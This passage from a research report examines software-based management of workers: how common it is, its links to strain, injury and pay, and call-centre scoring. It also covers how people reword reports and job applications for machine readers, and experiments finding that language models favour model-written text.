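The difference matters to a worker who wants to dispute a result, because the driver can't check a travel-time forecast the way the picker can check a division with a pencil. It also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover tools that fall outside its definition of AI, as the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026). The large surveys mostly covered what the software does, so they provide little evidence of how many workplaces use each technique.

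### What employers report

The highest estimates of how common these tools are come from employers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and counted a firm as a user if it had at least one of fifteen kinds of tool. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States use algorithmic management, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The rates vary by the function of the tool:

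| Function | Uses on the OECD's list | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules; allocating activities; assigning clients to workers; giving task instructions | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Completion of work; working time; speed; content or tone of conversations, calls and emails; location; fatigue or alertness; health and safety | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
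| Evaluation | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a leaderboard | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The picker's scanner would cover at least five of the fifteen uses, since it gives instructions, records completion, time and speed, and compares the result with a target. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms provide software for ten or more of these uses. European firms tend to have fewer types, and most Japanese firms that use any have only one. Across all six countries, more firms had tools that reward good performance (23%) than tools that sanction poor performance (14%).

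These figures show how many firms have a tool somewhere, not how many people work under it. A company that only records working hours on a computer counts as much as one that runs the whole loop. The OECD attributes its high rates to its broad definition.

A more recent European Commission poll, the Flash Eurobarometer published in October 2026, covered small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up, but not the largest employers. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these companies use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The 42% doesn't show how many companies manage workers with software, because it includes those that use AI only for other purposes, such as answering customers' emails. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%.

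The survey's figure for monitoring performance and productivity was 36%. EUbusiness reports this as a share of the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports it as a share of the companies that use the tools. The Brussels Times is almost certainly right, because 47% of all companies can't be using the tools for customer service if only 42% use them at all. If so, about 15% of the companies surveyed monitor performance this way, and about 13% use the tools for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. A study for the Commission by the research agency Visionary Analytics, reported by Euronews (2025), put the automation of managers' decisions in general at a quarter of European workplaces.

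### What workers report

Surveys of workers give lower rates. Interviewers for the AIM-WORK survey, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, called random mobile numbers between October 2024 and January 2025 and spoke to 70,316 people of working age across all 27 EU countries. They asked those with jobs whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes do things that managers typically do. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* that such systems allocate shifts or working hours for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. The systems also award points or prizes to 13%, rank 12% and give instructions that 10% have to follow.

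The harsher features of the two examples were rarer. Software sets the pace of work for 5% of EU workers. For 4%, customer ratings determine who gets tasks or shifts, and 7% could lose shifts automatically if their score fell too low. Monitoring, which this survey counted separately, was more common, and 37% said that a digital system tracks their working hours.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also found that about 7% of workers, many of them in transport and logistics, have their location or movements tracked and also receive automated direction, which is roughly the picker's situation. Another 9%, most often in finance and insurance, have their computer use or calls monitored and also receive automated evaluations. Only about 2% experience every form of monitoring and algorithmic management that the researchers identified. Workers who use AI tools as well as computers and phones reported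 an average of 0.9 of the eight management practices, compared with 1.6 among workers whose only digital tools are mobile devices.

Eurofound's own European Working Conditions Survey found still lower rates. Its interviewers spoke face to face with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries, according to the notes to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 17% of EU workers said a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, 16% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines when they work. In financial services, the first two figures were about twice as high. Without self-employed people, the three EU figures are 19%, 18% and 10%, according to Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026).

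Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who do platform work entirely online, such as programmers, translators and teachers, so the results don't cover drivers or couriers. Of the respondents, 78% said that software tracks their time, 67% that it monitors their messages and 53% that it records their screens or keystrokes. More than 40% receive warnings for substandard work, and between 20% and 27% work through platforms that suspend or dismiss people immediately. Eurofound classes 43% as under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy monitoring, rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and penalties. This group included more than half of the software developers, although such methods might seem better suited to simple, repetitive work.

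The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting people they could reach rather than drawing them at random, so the percentages may not hold for online platform workers in general. These workers are also a small part of the labour force. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* reports that platform work of all kinds makes up 2 to 5% of EU employment, based on representative surveys.

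### Why the rates differ so much

Rates of 79% among firms and 16% among workers can both be true. For example, ten firms might each have 100 workers, and eight of the firms might use software to allocate tasks, but only in a warehouse or call centre that employs 20 people. Then 80% of the firms would use the software, and it would manage 160 of the 1,000 workers, or 16%.

The gap is wider because the OECD and AIM-WORK define algorithmic management differently. The OECD counts a firm with a digital time clock as a user of algorithmic management, while AIM-WORK counts the clock only as monitoring. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object to the broader definition because it groups time clocks with intrusive surveillance, which makes it hard to study how either affects people.

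Wording can affect the results even when surveys all question workers. AIM-WORK's 24% for automatic scheduling is more than twice Eurofound's 10%, although the interviews took place at about the same time. AIM-WORK asked whether a digital device automatically allocates people's shifts, and Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines when they have to work. Someone whose manager draws up the rota and sends it through an app might say yes to the first question and no to the second. Workers also can't always tell whether a person or a program made a decision, and may not notice background monitoring. Managers probably know more about the tools their firm has bought, but less about how often each one affects a particular worker.

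The workers' answers are the better guide to how many people have to adapt to such systems. They suggest that software makes or shapes some management decisions for roughly a quarter of workers in the EU, and that far fewer work under the full loop. This report has no comparable survey of American workers to compare with the OECD's 90%, so the share affected in the United States may or may not be much higher than in the EU.

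Use of these tools is probably growing. In a 2022 pilot for AIM-WORK, a little over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers had their hours allocated automatically. In the main survey, over two years later, the figures were 23% and 32%. The researchers kept the core questions but switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews, which may account for some of the increase.

### What managers think of the tools

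In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use algorithmic management tools said that the tools improve their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, letting them decide faster and giving them more freedom to decide. Nobody checked whether the decisions were in fact better. American managers commonly believe that the tools reduce bias, whereas European and Japanese managers are more likely to see no effect or an increase.

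Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use such tools reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it is unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong, while 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. The same share said workers' physical and mental health had too little protection. In the Flash Eurobarometer, 49% of companies said they don't trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

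Companies often answer such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the same poll, 90% said that people make the decisions, and they described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. But a supervisor who approves a warning to the picker because the screen shows 93 items an hour has technically made a decision, and may know nothing about the forklift. Mistakes would be even harder to spot if the score came from a model that the supervisor didn't understand.

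Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said their firms have at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, and almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives. The OECD says more research is needed on how well these measures work. In Eurofound's working conditions survey, 26% of workers said a computer program decides some elements of their work, but only 15% of all workers said this and also said they have a clear procedure for raising a disagreement.

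## What does management by software do to workers?

A picker who loses half an hour to delays can still reach the target by working faster for the rest of the shift. Ideally, researchers would study what months of this do to people by switching the software on in randomly chosen warehouses and leaving it off in others, but employers rarely allow that. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare workers with and without such software, or from workers' own records and accounts. It points to a modest increase in strain. The evidence on injuries is disputed, and the evidence on pay is the most detailed.

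### Strain

Eurofound used its 2024 working conditions survey to compare EU employees who have a computer program managing their performance, tasks or hours with those who don't. Employees managed by software reported higher demands of almost every kind, with the largest differences in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. They were also more likely to experience *job strain*, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources a worker has for meeting them, such as autonomy and support.

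Performance monitoring had the worst results. Employees with both a strained job and automated monitoring reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of the two would predict, although this extra effect was small. Employees with scheduling software were more likely to have strained jobs, but the software seemed to soften the consequences of strain slightly. That second result was only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance.

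The survey questioned people once, so it can't show whether the software caused the strain. Algorithmic management is most common in finance, information and communications, and transport, where the work may be hectic anyway. Some employers in finance and transport monitor staff partly because regulations require it. Another large European survey found that some types of monitoring and algorithmic management had no significant implications for working conditions. The kind of system therefore seems to matter more than whether a workplace has one.

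A meta-analysis that pooled 70 independent samples from earlier studies found that electronic monitoring is associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. Performance targets and feedback may make the effects worse. These figures are also averages, so a few systems could be very harmful even if workers barely notice most of them.

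### Injury

Critics also make the more serious charge that pace targets injure people. Most of the argument has been about Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired, published the results of an 18-month investigation. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also described an internal Amazon study from 2020, Project Soteria, which linked faster work to more injuries and recommended changes that the company did not adopt.

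Amazon said the Senate report was factually wrong. It said that the Soteria analysis was flawed, that a later internal review had rejected it, and that the company's rate of recordable injuries had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019. A rate can fall and still be above average, so the decline doesn't refute the committee's main comparison. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pace, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in size and equipment, and some companies may report minor injuries more fully than others. The Soteria analysis is more relevant because it examined speed within one company, but outsiders would need its data to judge whether Amazon's criticism of it is right.

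Newer evidence has not settled the matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses (Annual) News Release* gives the official US figures for 2025, but these come from employers and don't record how fast the injured people had to work. The Yale Law Journal article *Data Laws at Work* cites studies in which algorithmic quotas pushed people to work fast enough to cause serious injury. The Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026) announced that a coalition of labour and community groups had asked the state's labour department in October 2026 to investigate safety at Amazon. Union members at one New York warehouse have won a state investigation, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that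 a workplace is unsafe, but it lets inspectors demand records that researchers can't.

People who lift and twist faster plausibly get hurt more often, and some of Amazon's own analysts thought so. It is much harder to say how many injuries the targets cause. A convincing study would follow a warehouse before and after a change in the target, with the same goods and shift lengths, and would not rely on the employer to count the injuries.

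### Pay

The evidence on pay is better because drivers obtained Uber's own records. Until early 2023, Uber's fares in the UK depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. It then introduced *dynamic pricing*, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on location, time, the likelihood of cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

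*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records the drivers requested under data protection law. It calculates hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, as a British employment tribunal had done. The other counts only trips and the drive to each pickup, as Uber prefers. Both measure pay before costs such as fuel and insurance, and the figures below are adjusted for inflation.

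| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, trips and pickups only | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of time on trips and pickups (first row divided by second) | about 60% | about 53% | |

The last row is a rough calculation from the averages, but it shows that most of the drop in earnings came from drivers spending more of their time waiting for the next job, which Uber doesn't pay for. Pay for a busy hour hardly fell.

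Only 114 drivers had records for every month of the two years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, though it is unclear from the study whether these figures are adjusted for inflation.

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the study's figures and that some of the study's claims were "totally false". According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average share over the week had been stable for several years. The study partly supports the last point. Uber's mean share per trip stayed at 25%, but its median share rose from 25% to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares while losing money on others.

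Uber can keep more money even if its average share of each fare stays the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average share is still 25% but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with Uber taking a larger share of higher fares. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24, an increase of 38%. Uber has to cover its other costs from this amount.

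Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay the next year. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and a score below 0 was worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. By 2024 the patterns had settled, and a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89, so drivers could in principle learn the new system as they had learned the old one.

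This part of the study is weaker than the pay figures. Models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted pay in 2023 fairly well, which would be odd if dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless. A score as bad as −54 suggests the model failed. The researchers noticed that one of the fields in Uber's records changed its meaning during 2022, which may be the cause.

The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Pay may have fallen because more drivers joined or passengers travelled less. The 258 drivers are a small fraction of about 100,000 in the UK. They had all signed up with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, so people with grievances may be over-represented. *FairFare* (2025), which pooled American drivers' records from 2017 to 2024, found an overall company share of 30%, but it combined several pricing systems and can't show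 the effect of any one of them.

Worker Info Exchange International has taken the dispute to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). In the Oxford study, pay fell by £3.14 an hour, and at that rate a driver logged in for about 32 hours a week all year would lose about £5,300. The claimed amount is therefore believable, but the court will still have to decide how much of the loss Uber caused.

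### A score for every call

Supervisors in call centres used to judge agents by listening to a few of their calls. Software can now score all of them. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents work under constant voice recording. This usually includes *sentiment analysis*, in which software estimates the attitude or emotion people express.

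Scoring every call can be fairer to the clerk than scoring a sample. Suppose a clerk handles 90% of calls well and a supervisor listens to five a month. In about one month in twelve, at least two of the five will be bad, and a good clerk will look careless. Over 400 calls, such bad luck mostly cancels out. But scoring more calls doesn't correct an error that always goes the same way. If the software wrongly fails one in ten good calls by clerks with a certain accent, a clerk with that accent who handles 90% of calls well will score about 81% every month.

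The union representatives suspected this kind of error. Many thought the software might be sensitive to accents and might put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Managers and suppliers usually replied that it analyses only the technical content of a call. The interviews don't establish who is right, and the clerks can't tell because they don't know the software's criteria. Some clerks had seen their scores drop without explanation. The representatives said that sentiment scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. If a fifth of a clerk's pay is variable, that is up to 8% of the total.

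Some call centres let clerks ask a manager to review a bad score, while in others this is difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where a manager could correct its mistakes. An employer that offers reviews may also treat its staff better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

In October 2026 the Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and estates, uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of each call (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff*, 2026). Many of the callers have recently lost a relative, and the company uses the scores partly to find ways for staff to sell more. A worker called the monitoring "the thin end of the wedge" and contrasted it with having someone listen in occasionally to check compliance. The Co-op replied that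 the AI is only a support tool and does not make decisions, but managers receive the pass and fail marks and use them to analyse how employees perform.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people work differently when an AI judges them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told them whether AI or humans would evaluate it. Those told to expect AI produced more, but the quality was lower even after accounting for the greater quantity, whether humans or a language model graded it. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. Unlike the surveys, an experiment can separate the effect of the evaluator from the kind of job people already have. But the participants did a single online task, and clerks who face the same customers and colleagues every day may take more care.

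### Gaming, evading and contesting the system

When workers don't know how a score works, they guess. One Uber driver told Binns and colleagues about a time when no jobs came. The driver wondered whether the app was punishing two recent refusals, and decided to accept the next offer whether it suited or not. Airbnb's *Understanding Double Negotiations in Algorithmic Evaluations* describes a similar problem, which it calls *double negotiation*, among 15 hosts who let rooms through the site. The hosts had to please both their guests and an algorithm whose criteria they could only partly see, and the uncertainty made some of them anxious.

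*The Invisible Cage*, a study of freelancers on an online labour platform, drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation. The platform kept its scoring formula secret, but freelancers still made business decisions to suit it. Some experimented with different kinds of contracts to see what would raise their score, while others took less work through the platform for fear of lowering it.

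Other workers try to give the software false information. Some office staff use gadgets that move the mouse to make them appear busy, and in 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity. Some Uber drivers instead tried to get back information they had lost. After fares disappeared from their weekly statements, they asked passengers what they had paid and worked out the company's share, until Uber banned the question.

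A person under complete control couldn't play any such tricks, but I would call a trick partial freedom only if it protects something the worker values. A clerk who marks a call as finished and then spends ten more minutes with a grieving caller is still serving the job's original purpose. The Russian peasants who pretended to consolidate their farms were protecting their strips of land. A courier who keeps the dot moving on the customer's map protects only the rating, and has to watch the map all day to do it.

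Tricks also leave the rules unchanged. If the company doesn't notice them, it learns nothing about what is wrong with its target, and if it does, it can close the loophole. Some tricks also make other workers' jobs harder. If a few pickers inflate their scans and the company resets the target to last month's average, their honest colleagues have to work faster.

Contesting a system can change the rules for everyone. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study by Jason Thatcher and colleagues, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, of how Wikipedia introduced ClueBot in 2010. The program removes spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods from articles without needing a person's approval, and at the time it caught about 70% of vandalism. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders about whether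 to approve it. Editors couldn't alter the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

Wikipedia's editors had advantages that most workers lack. They were volunteers who could leave without losing income, the encyclopedia depended on them, and the debate took place in public before the bot was approved. Call-centre staff often have none of these advantages. Pannini and Benassi found that employers frequently consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the software. The Wikipedia study shows that people can keep a say over a system that judges them, but it covers one unusual case and doesn't show how common this is.

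### What workers and employers gain

Many drivers choose app work because they can start and stop when they like. Software makes this easier because it can match passengers with whoever is logged in, so the platform doesn't need a rota. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimated how much American Uber drivers gained from this flexibility. They used the hours each driver chose to work to estimate the lowest pay that driver would accept at different times of the week. Drivers' earnings exceeded that minimum by more than twice as much as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Uber employed one of the researchers, and the data are older than dynamic pricing, but the finding makes sense because working an hour on a free evening is much easier for a parent than working an hour when the children need collecting from school.

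Lower hourly pay reduces this freedom, because drivers who need the same weekly income have to work more hours and have less choice about when to work. At the two average hourly pay rates in the Oxford study, a driver who needs £600 a week would have to be logged in for about 31 hours instead of 27.

Automated scheduling may also be better than a manager who gives the good shifts to friends, and a score that applies the same criteria to everyone can protect a clerk whom a supervisor dislikes. Both advantages are plausible, but the studies here measure how workers feel about the software, not how arbitrary their previous supervisors were. Pannini and Benassi say that data from every call also make it easier to find recurring problems and decide what training staff need. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists higher productivity, better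 planning and greater safety among the possible gains.

The evidence for productivity gains is weaker than vendors' claims. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* quotes vendors who promise increases of 22% to 32%, and notes that these figures leave out the potential cost of stress. Earlier psychological research also reported better performance, but the meta-analysis of 70 samples found no overall effect. Some systems may well raise output, as the AI evaluator did in the online experiment, but an employer would still need to check whether quality had changed. Consulting workers may help. Aloisi and De Stefano note that workers at three German firms kept the productivity gains and got better jobs when they had a say.

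### The software, the employer and the contract

Harsh targets existed long before computers, so some of the harm that people attribute to software may come from the employer. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the UK and Greece. The workers worried about new technology, but they tended to trace their worries to the company's culture, its business model and the balance of power at work, though people may be wrong about the causes of their own stress.

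Comparing employers that use similar tools gives stronger evidence. The Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes two groups of call-centre workers who both thought their AI sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The group whose employer let them use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave. Some employers used AI assessments only for coaching, so workers could ignore advice that didn't suit a particular call. Others fed the same kind of assessment directly into performance reviews, which often left out the circumstances of the call.

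Most of the fall in Uber drivers' hourly pay came from longer waiting, which their contract leaves unpaid. Drivers lose time and pay for fuel while they wait, but the waiting costs Uber very little. If Uber paid drivers for every hour they were logged in, it could use the same software to send out the same jobs, but it would lose money whenever it had too many drivers on the road. It would then have a reason to limit their number or help them plan their hours, as some drivers suggested it should. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues more broadly that companies can use dynamic pay to keep testing how little workers will accept because the labour market has left them too insecure to refuse.

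The software can still harm workers. It lets companies set a separate rate for each of a million trips and monitor every word of every call, which human dispatchers and supervisors couldn't do. It can also make it harder to find anyone who will take responsibility for this control. Bot Populi's *Algorithms Don’t Fire Workers, Employers Do* describes how a platform in India abruptly changed the customer rating below which it cut workers off. Hundreds of women, perhaps thousands, lost their work. When they went to the platform's offices to ask why, the managers said the matter was "out of our hands". Someone at the company had presumably chosen the new rating, but the women had no way to reach that person.

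### How far the adaptation goes

A worker's place on the scale of accommodation, subordination and change of purpose depends more on whether they can alter or refuse the system than on strain or low pay. An exhausted surgeon may still decide how to operate, while a clerk in a comfortable office may have no say at all.

Wikipedia's editors accommodated a bot that sometimes removed good edits. They had to live with it, but they could get its rules changed. An Uber driver with another source of income may also only be accommodating the app when learning which trips pay well this year. Drivers who depend on the app are subordinate to it. One said that they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". A clerk is also subordinate if their pay depends on secret criteria and they can't get a manager to listen to the call. A working review procedure would move that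 clerk back towards accommodation, even if the software stayed the same.

There is much less evidence that software has changed what workers think their job is for. People in the online experiment produced more work, but of lower quality, for an AI judge, but they may have been sensibly guessing what it would reward. The Co-op may have wanted to sell more to callers before it had AI. To detect a change in what workers think their job is for, researchers would have to remove the score and see whether people keep working in the way it rewarded.

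## How do people change what they write and say when a machine reads it?

Institutions also use software to judge people who don't work for them. Investors use it to read company reports, employers use it to sort applications, and some shoppers let it choose products. The people who write the reports, applications and product descriptions rarely know how the software works, but they have good reason to guess.

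### Company reports

American companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, which publishes them online. Investment funds use software to download these reports in bulk and trade on what it finds. When Luke Ellis was chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, he was coached to avoid words and phrases that such software might pick up.

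Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, tested whether companies in general do this. They used the SEC's download records and counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. A download doesn't prove that software read the report, but no person could read so many, and five of the ten heaviest downloaders were well-known hedge funds that trade by computer. The researchers estimated each new report's machine readership from downloads of the company's reports over the previous year.

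Companies that could expect more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by formatting tables so that programs could recognise them. When expected machine readership was one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies) higher, machine readability was up to 0.24 standard deviations higher. The number of non-machine downloads made no difference.

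The companies also changed their wording. Researchers had long measured the tone of reports with a general Harvard dictionary of negative words, which includes terms like "liability" that are neutral in accounting. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and it became a standard tool for software that scores reports. After that, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the new list. An increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with about 0.1 fewer of these words per 100, compared with an average of 1.6. The same companies did not cut back on the Harvard words, so they may have been replacing the newly listed words with synonyms. The words that declined most across all companies included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

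The recovery from the financial crisis also gave companies reason to sound more cheerful after 2011, but those with many machine readers and those with few had followed the same trend until that year and then diverged. Companies about to raise money cut more negative words, and those at high risk of lawsuits cut fewer, as one would expect if managers were choosing their words deliberately. Executives of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive on calls with investors, according to voice-analysis software, even after allowing for how earnings compared with forecasts.

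Investors no longer have to rely on counting words, and there is less evidence on how companies write for newer AI models. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025), a post on a corporate law site, describes a study by the business professor Keren Bar-Hava of 108 management reports that 27 leading American firms published between 2021 and 2024. The reports' tone became steadily more positive, even when performance declined. That fits the earlier pattern, but it doesn't show that machine readers were the cause, since executives may have copied one another or used AI to draft the reports.

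### Job applicants and the AI they imagine

Companies could look up the list of negative words. Job applicants usually have much less information, and many rely on a general idea of what AI is like.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In a typical study, people imagined applying for a job or a college place, learned that either an AI or a person would assess them, and then described how they approach tasks. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, people who were told nothing about assessment averaged 5.42 on a 7-point scale for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for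 the AI.

People have nothing at stake in an imaginary application, so the researchers also offered 1,789 people a chance to join a real pool of paid research participants. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The typical ranking mixed the two kinds evenly for a human assessor and was more analytical for an algorithm, by the equivalent of moving one analytical attribute up two places. This is a small effect, but it could change who gets a job. If an employer required an analytical score above 6, 27% of the participants who did the questionnaire twice would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. But the researchers chose that cut-off, and some people's answers would have changed between the two surveys anyway.

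The effect depended on what people believed about AI. When applicants first had to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical rather than more. Nobody had told them what the algorithm rewarded, so people can adapt to a requirement the system doesn't have. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

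Job applicants describe changing how they speak and act for AI interviewers, which record a candidate's answers without a person present. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected interviews and Reddit comments about these systems. One applicant said, "You start answering like you're writing SEO copy", meaning text written to rank highly in a search engine. Others forced smiles or held eye contact because they assumed the software was tracking their faces. These accounts come from people who chose to discuss the subject, so they can't show how common such tactics are.

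The experiments measured how people described themselves, not what they were like or what they valued. They therefore don't show that we become what we believe AI wants to see, or that "our humanity is lost" in the process, as de Bellis says in a University of St.Gallen press release. They also provide evidence against a lasting change, since people who switched from an AI assessor to a human one several days later described themselves as less analytical again. Changing one's self-description for an AI assessor is accommodation, the mildest of the three degrees of adaptation, unless the applicant has no other way to get a job. The corporate study has the same limit, since it measured managers' words and voices but not whether they had come to believe their own optimism.

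Someone who gives the same polished answers in a hundred interviews might eventually start to believe those answers describe them. To test this, researchers would need to follow applicants for months and question them when no job was at stake. Education researchers already use a version of this design. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some students use AI to study a topic, then tested everyone without it, and found that the gains from using AI appeared immediately and were still present a week later.

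### What language models choose

Some guesses about machine readers are correct. Several experiments have found that language models tend to choose text that a language model wrote.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Each model had to recommend one, and saw each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Human raters, who didn't know who had written what, chose between the same kinds of pairs. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written text.

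| | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people is important because the models might simply have written better descriptions. People preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality may explain part of those results, but for products they preferred the human-written descriptions by a wide margin. Only 13 people, all research assistants, rated the texts, so the human percentages are rough.

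If each model favoured its own writing, a seller would need a different version of a page for every AI. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found almost no sign of this. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was to all five models, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public and anyone can check the calculation.

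*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Several models rewrote only the summary at the top, and each then chose between its own summary and the original. The larger models strongly favoured their own, by 67 to 82 percentage points after adjusting for measurable features of the writing such as length and tone. The highest figure, for GPT-4o, means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Models often favoured their own even when human judges thought the original was better. Results were mixed when models compared their summaries with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's.

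Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists and estimated that a candidate who used the same model as the employer was 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. But each pool contained the same five candidates twice, once with each summary. Real applicants differ in experience and skills, so style should matter less. The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who or what had written the text cut the gap from 82 points to 61, and combining its vote with those of two small models with little bias cut it to 30.

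The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but research from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports an advantage that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models have difficulty treating equally qualified résumés as equal. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes that make models' judgements least stable.

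### Writing for AI search and shopping agents

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of clicking through search results, and some let an AI agent compare products for them. People may therefore see a shop's or news site's page only if software selects it first. Marketers have responded with *generative engine optimisation*, which means writing pages so that AI systems will find, quote or recommend them. A hotel might replace a paragraph about its charm with a list of facts that answer likely questions, such as whether it has parking.

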